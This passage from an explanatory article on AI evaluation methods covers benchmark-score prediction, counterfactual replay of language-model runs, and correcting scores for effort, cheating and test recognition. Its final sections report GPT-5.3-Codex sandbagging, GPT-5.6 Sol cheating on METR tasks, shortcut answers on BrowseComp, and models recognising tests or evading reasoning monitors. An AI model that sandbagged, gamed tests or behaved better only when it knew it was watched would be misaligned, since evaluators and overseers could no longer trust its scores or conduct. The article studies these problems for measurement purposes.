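| 64 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The map helps a lot when the evaluator can ask only a few questions. With 64 questions, it is barely better than the plain average on MedQA and much worse on MATH. Helm and colleagues recommend mixing the two and giving the plain average more weight as the sample grows. On MATH with 64 questions, though, the mixture's estimate was still off by 6.1 points, so the model's own marks had too little weight.

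Helm and colleagues prove that, with enough old models, the score of the nearest model on the map becomes a better estimate than one from a small sample. The proof assumes that models close together on the map have similar scores and that every new model has close neighbours. The second assumption fails for a model that is better than all earlier ones. Because the estimate is copied from an old model, it can never exceed the best old score, a limit that Helm and colleagues acknowledge for frontier models.

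They argue that most evaluators work on something else, such as checking whether a change to an existing model has made it worse. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), merging and distillation produce more variants than anyone can test in full, and a variant usually does have closely related models. But even for these variants, an average error of 3.9 points is too large to reveal a 2-point loss. A paired comparison of the original and the variant on the same questions would be more sensitive.

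### Filling in a table of benchmark scores

An evaluator often has no answers from the new model on the benchmark of interest but knows its scores on others. The launch announcement may give results for mathematics and programming but not for web browsing. BenchPress can estimate the missing scores from the table in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. The table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of its cells are filled.

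This is possible because the columns resemble each other. In simplified form, BenchPress gives each model two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark an average level a and two weights, v₁ and v₂:

predicted log-odds = a + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The first number roughly measures general strength, since its weight has the same sign on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates models that do relatively well on coding and long documents from those that do relatively well on competition mathematics and web research. Mathematicians call a table of this form low-rank, and this one has rank 2.

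Suppose a benchmark has a = 0.4, v₁ = 0.8 and v₂ = −0.5, and a new model has u₁ = 1.5 and u₂ = 0.6. The predicted log-odds are 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.3, or a score of 79%. Without the v₂u₂ term, the prediction would be 83%. To find these values, the software holds the benchmarks' values fixed and solves for the models', then does the reverse, and repeats this many times. It uses a new model's known scores to estimate u₁ and u₂, then uses those to predict the missing scores.

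*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* gives two kinds of evidence for using two factors. The first is that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation between models in blocks of the table with no empty cells. But these blocks are tiny. One has six models and 13 benchmarks, and two factors can describe six models fairly well however many factors the scores really depend on. The second kind of evidence is more convincing. Two factors also predicted hidden scores best, including when the hidden scores belonged to newer models.

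With half of a model's scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points, but the error varied about 40-fold between models. BenchPress can partly distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones by checking how much several prediction methods disagree and how many similar models and benchmarks the table contains. For the fifth of predictions that it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points.

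The predictions also put two models in the right order on a benchmark 84% of the time, or 92% when their true scores differed by at least 5 points. GPT-5.5 predicted scores more accurately than BenchPress when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, with a median error of 3.5 points. It did no better than BenchPress when the names were hidden, so it may have memorized some of the scores.

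A stricter test predicts scores for 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, using only models released before each one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is an artefact, because the test counts each known score as an error of zero. For a model with 25 scores in the table, ten known scores add ten zeros, so the median of all 25 errors is the third-smallest of the 15 real ones. The figure for one known score is the most reliable of the three because it is almost unaffected by these zeros.

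The test also begins just after reasoning models had arrived, so it can't show how well BenchPress would have predicted the first of them. Other results in the paper suggest that the first models of a new kind are hard to predict. BenchPress made larger errors without the models most similar to the new one, and when it learned only from the oldest third of the table instead of the middle third. Removing other models from the same company made no clear difference, so a shared pattern of strengths seems to matter more than a shared developer.

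Table completion assumes that new models vary in the same few ways as old ones. If a new training method greatly improved work on websites but not exam answers, two numbers fitted to earlier models couldn't represent that difference. The paper treats rank 2 as a property of the current table that may change with future releases.

The table also mixes configurations, because companies and independent testers ran the models with different prompts, harnesses and reasoning budgets. BenchPress therefore predicts the score that somebody would probably publish. In the notation of the first section, it estimates Y(m, c, T) for an unknown configuration c.

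### Predicting from training compute

While a model is still being planned, it has no answers or scores, so a developer can only estimate its performance from its planned size and the amount of text it will learn from. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) is an early test of how well these predict benchmark scores. It covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, and the largest model used about 100,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

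Epoch AI worked in two steps. It first used scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Epoch AI then converted each loss into the compute needed to reach it with the best balance of size and text, and fitted an S-shaped curve from compute to benchmark score:

score = lowest + (highest − lowest) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

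Here x is the logarithm of compute, x₀ is the point where the score is halfway up, and k is the steepness. To test the curve, Epoch AI hid the models with the most compute, fitted the curve to the others and predicted the hidden scores. For overall scores on two large collections of tasks, the average error was 6 points when the prediction reached up to ten times more compute, and it grew as the prediction reached further.

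Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. The prediction error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for others, especially multiple-choice ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty with multiple-choice tasks to the calculations that turn a model's raw predictions into a score, which weaken the link between the score and the loss. The paper explains past results and does not test forecasts.

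Epoch AI also warns that the method only works once some models have made progress on the task. If all the known models score close to the lowest possible value, it is hard to estimate how steep the curve is from their results. Suppose the best model so far scores 3% on a task where guessing earns nothing. If the log-odds rise by 2 with every tenfold increase in compute, a model with 100 times as much compute will score 63%. If they rise by 1.5, it will score 38%.

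### Models trained in a new way

Epoch AI's curve assumes that models with equal loss have equal scores. That was reasonable when next-token prediction made up most of a model's training. Reasoning models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems, and they also write long reasoning during the test. Neither changes the model size or amount of training text used in the scaling law, so the curve would predict the same score for a reasoning model and its simpler predecessor if they had the same first stage of training.

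*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) deals with this by predicting attainable scores. For each amount of compute used in the first stage of training, it estimates a score near the top of the range that finished models have reached, fitting this boundary separately for four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. A developer can use the boundary to estimate roughly what good further training could achieve. It doesn't predict any particular model's score, and a new training recipe may exceed it, as the paper acknowledges.

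Another option is to ignore compute and extrapolate capability over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and finds that the best available model improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continued for three years, the gain would be 1.65 units by October 2028, which could be converted into scores on individual benchmarks. But this forecasts the score of whichever model is best at a given date, not of a particular model. The ten leading models were within about 0.2 units of each other, equal to more than four months of progress, so even a perfectly accurate trend would leave that much uncertainty about any one of them.

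Such a trend doesn't depend on how developers achieve the gains, so a new training method affects it less than it affects a compute curve. Extrapolating it still means assuming that developers will keep finding new methods at about the same rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast made at that date from earlier models would therefore have depended on an innovation that was barely present in its data.

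The scale can also change. METR, a research organization, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, and in 2026 it revised its set of tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared the two versions on the seven models with results from both. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so joining the two series without adjustment would distort the trend.

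Outsiders can hardly test compute-based predictions for the newest models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* collected public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026. Compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models, but none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR result. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR result.

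## Can a single recorded run be replayed under other settings?

All the estimates so far concern average scores, but after a failure people often ask about one run. For example, an agent might work on a task for an hour, delete the wrong file and fail, and someone wants to know whether it would have succeeded with a clearer prompt. Rerunning the task with that prompt shows how often the agent succeeds, but not what would have happened in the run that failed.

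### The next run and the failed run

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 40% of runs with prompt 1 and in 60% with prompt 2, and a run with prompt 1 has just failed. A new run with prompt 2 has a 60% chance of success, but the chance that this run would have succeeded with prompt 2 could be higher or lower. It could be higher if prompt 2 fixes the mistakes that prompt 1 causes, or lower if the run had bad luck that would have made it fail under either prompt.

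*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to language models. Association is about patterns in observed data. Intervention is about what happens when something is changed, and a rerun answers questions of this kind. A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a case already observed if something had been different, with everything the change didn't affect, including luck, staying the same. By this stricter definition, the unmeasured average scores in earlier sections are effects of interventions, not counterfactuals.

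### Reusing the random draws

In a language model, the luck comes from one identifiable step. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, draws one of them at random. If the evaluator can keep the sampler's random numbers and change only the probabilities, the result is a replay of the same run under a new prompt. The Gumbel-max method makes this possible by writing the draw as

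next token = the token t with the largest value of log p(t) + u(t)

Here p(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is the noise, a random number drawn separately for each token from a bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, each token is chosen with probability exactly p(t). Running two prompts or two models with the same noise is called coupled generation.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The original prompt gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the sampler draws B, so B's noise must have exceeded A's by more than log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A new prompt raises A's probability to 0.7, so the sampler now draws B only if the difference in noise is more than log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The difference exceeds 0.41 in 40% of draws and 0.85 in 30%, so three quarters of the draws that gave B would still give B. The replay therefore changes B to A with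 probability 0.25, while a fresh draw would give A with probability 0.7.

If the sampler had originally drawn A, the replay would always give A again, because A's advantage only grew. Averaged over many runs, the replay gives A in 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 of cases, the same share as fresh draws, though which runs end in A can differ.

The probability of 0.25 applies if the evaluator saved only the token. Saving the noise as well gives a definite answer. In Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, the software saves the state of the random-number generator at every token, which takes little memory. Saving only the initial seed isn't enough when the replay starts partway through the text, because the generator would restart from its first numbers. If nobody saved any of this, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues draws noise values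 at random from those that would have produced the observed text, which gives a range of possible replays.

### Why the recorded frequencies can't settle it

The answer of 0.25 depends on the Gumbel-max formula. Other assumptions about the noise fit the same output frequencies, 0.6 and 0.7 for A, but give different answers for the run that produced B.

| Assumption about the noise | Chance that B becomes A |
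|---|---|
| The same Gumbel noise applies under both prompts | 0.25 |
| The noise under the new prompt has nothing to do with the old noise | 0.70 |
| One random number r between 0 and 1 decides: the old prompt gives A when r is below 0.6, the new one when r is above 0.3 | 1.00 |

Recording more runs doesn't show which of the three assumptions is right, because all three predict the same frequencies under each prompt. Statisticians call a quantity like this, a single run's outcome under a different prompt, unidentifiable. Ravfogel and colleagues state the general result that two causal models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different counterfactuals.

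The third assumption is contrived, but ordinary samplers can also give different replays. One method, inverse transform sampling, lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the token where a random number lands. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the number lands in B's stretch, from 0.5 to 0.7. A new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which moves B's stretch to 0.2 to 0.6. A random number that picked B would now pick C half the time, even though B's probability has doubled. Gumbel-max would always keep B here, because it has a property that *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) calls counterfactual stability, meaning a replay can switch to another token only if that token's probability grew by a larger factor than that of the token originally drawn.

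Whether a single language model run would have gone differently can depend on how the sampler is programmed, even when that detail has no effect on average scores. If the evaluator knows the sampler and saved its random numbers, the replay at least shows what that particular software would have done. Otherwise, using Gumbel-max is a modelling choice, and the stability assumption favours replays that resemble the original.

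One can still set limits without assuming anything about the noise. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), by Tian and Pearl, deals with a similar problem from medicine and law, namely the probability that a patient would have stayed healthy without an exposure, given that the exposure and the disease both occurred. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) credits them with the tightest possible bounds when only experimental and observational data are available. If p is the success rate with the old prompt and q the rate with the new one, the bounds for a failed run are

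(q − p) / (1 − p) ≤ chance that it would have succeeded ≤ q / (1 − p)

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off there. For the invented agent, with rates of 40% and 60%, this gives anything from 33% to 100%, which is nearly useless. If prompt 2 succeeded in 95% of runs, the range would be 92% to 100%, and if it succeeded in 5%, the range would be 0% to 8%. Ordinary reruns can therefore nearly answer the question when the new prompt almost always works or almost never does. The rates have to come from the task that failed, not from the benchmark as a whole.

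The lower bound would be exact if prompt 2 never turned a success into a failure. Counterfactual stability guarantees this for a single choice between two tokens, but not for a whole run, because one changed token alters the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

### How far a replay follows the original

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short story about a Captain Lyra whose search for treasure ends in regret. They then renamed her Maeve and let the model continue from the end of the first sentence. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the saved noise, it followed the original for another sentence and a half before diverging, and Maeve ended up reunited with a lost love. Deleting the adjective "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words, while renaming the ship introduced a rival captain.

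They measured the same effect on 2,000 prompts by replacing one token in each response and regenerating the rest, doing this twice per response. With both models they tested, the text stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise. This also held for inverse transform sampling in a further test on Llama, though the replays were less close to the original than with Gumbel-max. These results show that the method does what its designers intended, but closeness to the original isn't evidence that a replay is correct, because what counts as correct depends on the sampler.

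The story also shows that the result depends on the exact edit. Yang and colleagues argue that a question such as "what if the patient had been a woman?" has no single answer until someone writes the new text, because many wordings express the same change. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to test "a clearer prompt" has to write that prompt before replaying the run.

### Giving two models the same luck

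Coupled generation also helps with average scores, where identifiability is not a problem. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave different models the same noise on the same questions. The expected difference between their scores stays the same, but the estimate of it can become less noisy:

variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance

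The covariance measures how much the two models tend to be right or wrong together when they share noise. If it is positive, sharing noise removes some of the random variation from the comparison, much as giving both models the same questions removes differences in difficulty.

In a comparison of Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions, using shared noise reduced the number of samples needed to reach an error of about 3.4 points by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, but there was essentially no reduction for very different models. There is also no reduction if the evaluator turns sampling off and always takes the most probable token, as is common on multiple-choice tests. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report similar results on mathematics and programming tasks, where sampled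 answers are longer.

Shared noise can change the result when a judge compares two models' answers and the evaluator counts wins. Suppose two identical models each give a good answer half the time. With separate noise, each beats the other in 25% of comparisons by luck, but with shared noise they always tie. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested six Llama variants on 500 chat questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit copy, which stores numbers less precisely, tied for first with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone.

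They also construct an example in which the model that ranks last of three with separate noise ranks first with shared noise. They suggest that apparent advantages in existing rankings may therefore be products of randomness. In their example, however, the order changes because the ranking counts wins and ignores losses. Each model's wins minus losses is the same with either kind of noise, so ranking the models by that difference would give the same order both times.

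### Keeping the meaning of an action

Reusing the noise from a recorded run makes the same token more likely, which can mislead when the token's meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear is replaced by a lion and option 2 now means facing the animal, a token-level replay makes option 2 more likely, even though the agent originally chose the cautious action.

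Their method first labels the action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous. It infers which meaning the agent would probably have chosen in the new scene, then picks among the actions with that meaning according to the model's own probabilities. If the inferred meaning is cautious and the model gives the two cautious options probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the method chooses them with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. It needs only samples of the model's output, so it also works on services that give no access to the model's internals, but taking enough samples can be expensive.

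Pona and colleagues tested it on 250 short biographies by GPT-2-XL, after altering the model's internal activity so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession differed from the original in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for the token-level method. When they changed a word in the prompts for Reddit comments, the emotion changed in 2% of cases with GPT-2-XL, compared with 32% for the token-level method. With a small Llama model, the figures were 5% and 37%.

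These figures mostly show that the method preserves what it was built to preserve. Whether a replay should preserve those things depends on the question being asked. Ravfogel and colleagues had used token-level replays to find that this kind of gender edit also changes people's professions, an unwanted side effect. A method that holds the profession fixed would largely hide that effect. Similarly, if an evaluator labels an agent's actions as honest or dishonest and holds those labels fixed in the replay, the evaluator can't learn from it whether the new prompt makes the agent more honest.

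### When the environment responds

An agent's environment has its own randomness, such as network delays or a customer's mood, and the evaluator usually can't record it. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone tried to infer this randomness in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026). In their experiment, an operator asks a language model to configure a 5G base station. The model sends the settings, the network returns its speeds and delays, and the model writes a report. The operator then asks what the report would have said if the request had been different.

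The method replays the model's part with the saved noise to get the new settings. A neural network uses the recorded speeds and delays to estimate the random conditions in the original run. A simplified simulator then applies the new settings under those conditions, and the model writes the new report.

The "real" network was itself a detailed emulator, so Farzaneh and colleagues could rerun it with the same random seed to get the true counterfactual outcome. Over 100 test cases, a replay in a simplified simulator, using the original run's randomness, predicted this outcome more accurately than a fresh run on the real network. The average error was 0.15 for the replay and 0.28 for the fresh run on network speed, and 0.35 and 0.52 on delay. A judge model chose the replay's report as the closest to the true one in 92 of the 100 cases.

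This is stronger evidence than closeness to the original, because the estimates could be checked against a true answer. But that answer is partly a convention, because it is whatever the emulator produces with the same seed, and when the new request changes the number of users, the same random numbers may decide different events. The replay also became less accurate with cruder simulators. Farzaneh and colleagues can generate a set of reports that contains a sufficiently accurate one with a chosen probability, but this guarantee requires calibration on true counterfactual outcomes, which a real network can't supply.

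Each of their episodes contains a single round of action and response, and they leave longer interactions to future work. An agent that fixes software may take hundreds of actions. Once a replay opens a different file from the one in the log, the recorded responses no longer apply, and the evaluator needs a working copy of the environment to continue. No such copy exists if the environment includes a live website or a human customer. The saved noise also stops being useful after the two runs diverge, because random numbers that helped choose a file name in the original run may help choose an unrelated word in the replay.

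Commercial services often hide the token probabilities and random numbers that outsiders would need to replay a run. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that providers could still use coupled generation internally, or share the probabilities with a testing platform. Comparing models from different companies is harder, because the method attaches noise to each token and the companies divide text into tokens differently.

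Some questions about a single run can be answered without saved noise. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether ten more minutes would have helped an agent that ran out of time. The extra time comes after the recorded part ends, so the evaluator can restore the final state of the agent and its environment, continue from there several times with fresh noise, and count the successes. This fails if the agent knew its time limit, because with ten more minutes it might have planned differently from the start.

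## What if the model had tried harder, not cheated, or not recognised the test?

An evaluator can set the prompt, the harness, the time limit and even the sampler's random numbers, but can't directly set a model's conduct. An evaluator may suspect that a model gave up early, took a forbidden shortcut, or behaved well only because it recognised the test, but can't simply rerun the test without that conduct. In the notation Y(m, c, T), effort, honesty and recognition aren't arguments of the function, because they result from the model, the configuration and the tasks together. The evaluator therefore has to change something else that influences the conduct, and then show that this changed the conduct and little else.

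### Why a score is a lower bound

When a model solves a hard task without cheating, it has shown that it can. When it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have misread a tool, stopped too soon or run out of tokens. A score on a test of ability is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to bring the score closer to the model's actual ability with better prompts and tools, more attempts, larger budgets and sometimes further training.

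METR's *Autonomy evals guide* offers guidance on estimating ability when such a gap may remain, and also warns against overestimating it. Evaluators often excuse failures they consider spurious, meaning caused by something incidental and easy to fix. If some of those failures were real, the estimate is too high. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator drops 20 failures as spurious. The score rises to 40 of 80, or 50%. If only 10 were spurious, the score should have been 40 of 90, or 44%.

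A model's capability also has no definite value until someone specifies how much help and money the model may use. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines the success rate for a stated method, set of tasks, harness, budget and amount of information.

### Success against token budget

The token budget is the easiest part of effort to vary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran agents at a range of token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that the reported score is only a lower bound if the success rate is still rising where the evaluation stops.

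One set of runs at the largest budget can be enough to draw such a curve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave security agents one spending limit and calculated the success rates at smaller limits from the same runs. This is valid because the agents didn't know their budget and so couldn't plan around it. The runs contain no information about larger budgets.

AISI and the security company Irregular studied larger token budgets on cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

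Gains were similar on other kinds of work. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%.

A small token budget mostly cuts off long tasks. AISI found that each tenfold increase in the time a skilled human would take multiplies the tokens an agent needs by roughly five to ten (an exponent of about 0.7 to 1). One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have scored zero, however much they differed in ability.

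The token budget affects a model's time horizon, a popular summary of what agents can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For one recent model, AISI's estimate on cyber tasks rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so progress also looks faster with a larger budget. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

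AISI therefore recommends stating a time horizon with its conditions. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

Extrapolating from runs with small token budgets may overestimate the score at a larger budget. Suppose a model scores 40% with 2.5 million tokens and gains 4 points with each doubling. Fifty million tokens is 4.3 doublings away, so the estimate would be 57%. But the gains must shrink at some point before the score reaches 100%, and the smaller runs don't show where. AISI lists how to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs as an open question.

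### When a flat curve supports a ceiling

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested reached a plateau within its usual token budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where it gets no feedback. A plateau with a plausible cause like this is good evidence that more tokens alone wouldn't raise the score.

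The evidence is stronger if the curve stays flat over at least a tenfold increase in the token budget, with several runs per task. The harness also has to let the agent use the extra tokens. An agent whose memory fills up after a million tokens may level off there regardless of its ability, so AISI gave its agents a tool for compacting their history. A plateau from an older model is weak evidence about a newer one, because AISI and Irregular found that recent models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained less.

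None of this rules out a better method. *AgentXploit* (2026) compared agents on a benchmark of known security flaws. OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded on 38.4% of tasks with its default token limit and 45.8% with four times as many tokens. With the same limit as AgentXploit, the paper's own system, it reached 46.3%. Its curve had almost stopped rising, yet AgentXploit, which divides the work between an agent that analyses and one that attacks, reached 59.3%. Anyone who took the plateau for a limit on what agents could do at that budget would have been 13 points too low. (The developers of AgentXploit presumably put more work into their own system than into Codex, so the gap may overstate the advantage of the method itself.)

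A plateau is better evidence of a real ceiling when several quite different methods level off at the same score. Even then, someone may invent a better harness after the evaluation. METR has outlined research that could inform a "safety margin" for such later improvements. The margin is hard to choose because one large enough to cover any conceivable improvement would make almost every model look dangerous. METR (2024) proposes an example protocol that is meant to avoid being overly conservative.

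### Testing elicitation on a hidden ability

More tokens and better tools help a model that is working towards the right answer, but they may not help one that is sandbagging, or failing on purpose. According to the newsletter article *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 system cards*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally sandbagged on capability tests such as biology trivia without being told to.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both report that monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging. The second cautions that monitors may find sandbagging harder to catch in Mythos 5.1, because it is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

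Researchers can check an elicitation method on a model whose hidden ability they already know. One design is to train a capable model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers measure its score with and without the password, and a second team that doesn't know the password then tries to bring the ability back. The result is

recovered share = (score after elicitation − score while hiding) / (score with password − score while hiding)

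Suppose the model scores 80% with the password, 30% without it and 70% after elicitation. The second team has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, a share of 0.8.

If the second team used further training, it may have taught the ability instead of recovering it. The team can check for this by giving the same training to a model that never had the ability. If that model also starts at 30% and rises to 55%, new learning could explain 25 of the 40 points gained, and only the remaining 15 are clear evidence of recovery.

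Even complete recovery would be limited evidence about other models. Training a model to fail without a password may create a habit that is easy to undo, and the same method might not work on a model that had learned to hide an ability by itself. Real evaluations also have no score with the password to compare against, so when further elicitation brings no gain, the evaluator can't tell whether the method has recovered everything or failed.

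### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating makes a score wrong in the other direction. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same standard harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating.

METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR's method fits an S-shaped curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

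chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR counts the runs it flagged as cheating.

| Treatment of flagged runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes about an honest attempt |
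|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would have failed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have succeeded as often as unflagged runs on tasks of similar length |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | It would have succeeded |

The choice also determines how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is above Sol's lowest estimate and far below its highest.

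Suppose that in ten runs of a task, a model succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in two and cheats in six. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the flagged runs as failures, 80% if it counts them as successes and 50% if it discards them. If the model had also attempted those six runs honestly, its success rate over all ten would have been between 20% and 80%. These limits hold regardless of why the model cheated, but only if the evaluator caught all the cheating. All three rules count any cheating that METR missed as an honest success.

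Discarding the flagged runs also relies on an assumption, that honest attempts would have succeeded as often as the remaining runs did. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, honest attempts would have failed more often, and discarding the flagged runs overstates its capability. If it cheats wherever a shortcut is available, regardless of difficulty, discarding them biases the estimate much less.

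Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Without the long tasks, METR has to extrapolate the curve's 50% point from shorter ones.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, and no tasks longer than four hours are left. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about 43 hours. If the success rate on the four-hour tasks were 85% instead, the curve would cross at more than 700 hours. A few extra successes can cause a change that large, which explains how the real interval could stretch from 13 to 11,400 hours.

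The interval for the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, is much narrower, but it covers only statistical uncertainty, taking the rule as given. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model could have legitimately solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless drew a conclusion about risk from Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research work and would not enable fully automated AI research. This evidence supports a rough judgement about a distant threshold, but it can't establish whether the horizon is closer to 11 hours or to 71. The judgement also depends on scores from the model's developer and on the assumption that Sol is no great exception to the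 trend.

### Rerunning the task without the shortcut

Sometimes the evaluator can remove the opportunity to cheat and measure an honest attempt. Anthropic did this in a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, an improved check flagged 11 answers that a multi-agent version of the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

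If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%, which would have been too low, while leaving the score unchanged would have made it slightly too high. The model's success rate on the flagged questions, 73%, was below its average. This would make sense if models take shortcuts on harder questions, but 11 questions are too few to establish that. Anthropic marked three further answers, from a single-agent run, as wrong without repeating the questions.

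The remedy worked because Anthropic could remove the leaks without changing the questions. Long software tasks are harder to repair, and a model may find another weakness. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a rerun with clearer rules might produce more honest attempts. But the rerun would measure the model under a new prompt, and if the stricter wording also made the model more hesitant to use legitimate methods, its score would underestimate what it could do honestly under the old prompt.

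### How often models recognise a test

Recognition matters most in tests of conduct, such as whether a model helps with a crime or deceives its user, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail and other serious crimes. The model had often stated that it was in a test, and the scenarios were all variants of three stories, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

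How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises a test. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested much less than GPT-5.5 did in tests by the safety organization Apollo Research. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it.

Anthropic also looks for recognition inside the network. An investigator, equipped with tools that interpret the model's internal activity, reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of recognition connect to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the shares of transcripts at or above that level from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

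| Model | Transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Mythos 5.2 and its sister version Fable 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) adds that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

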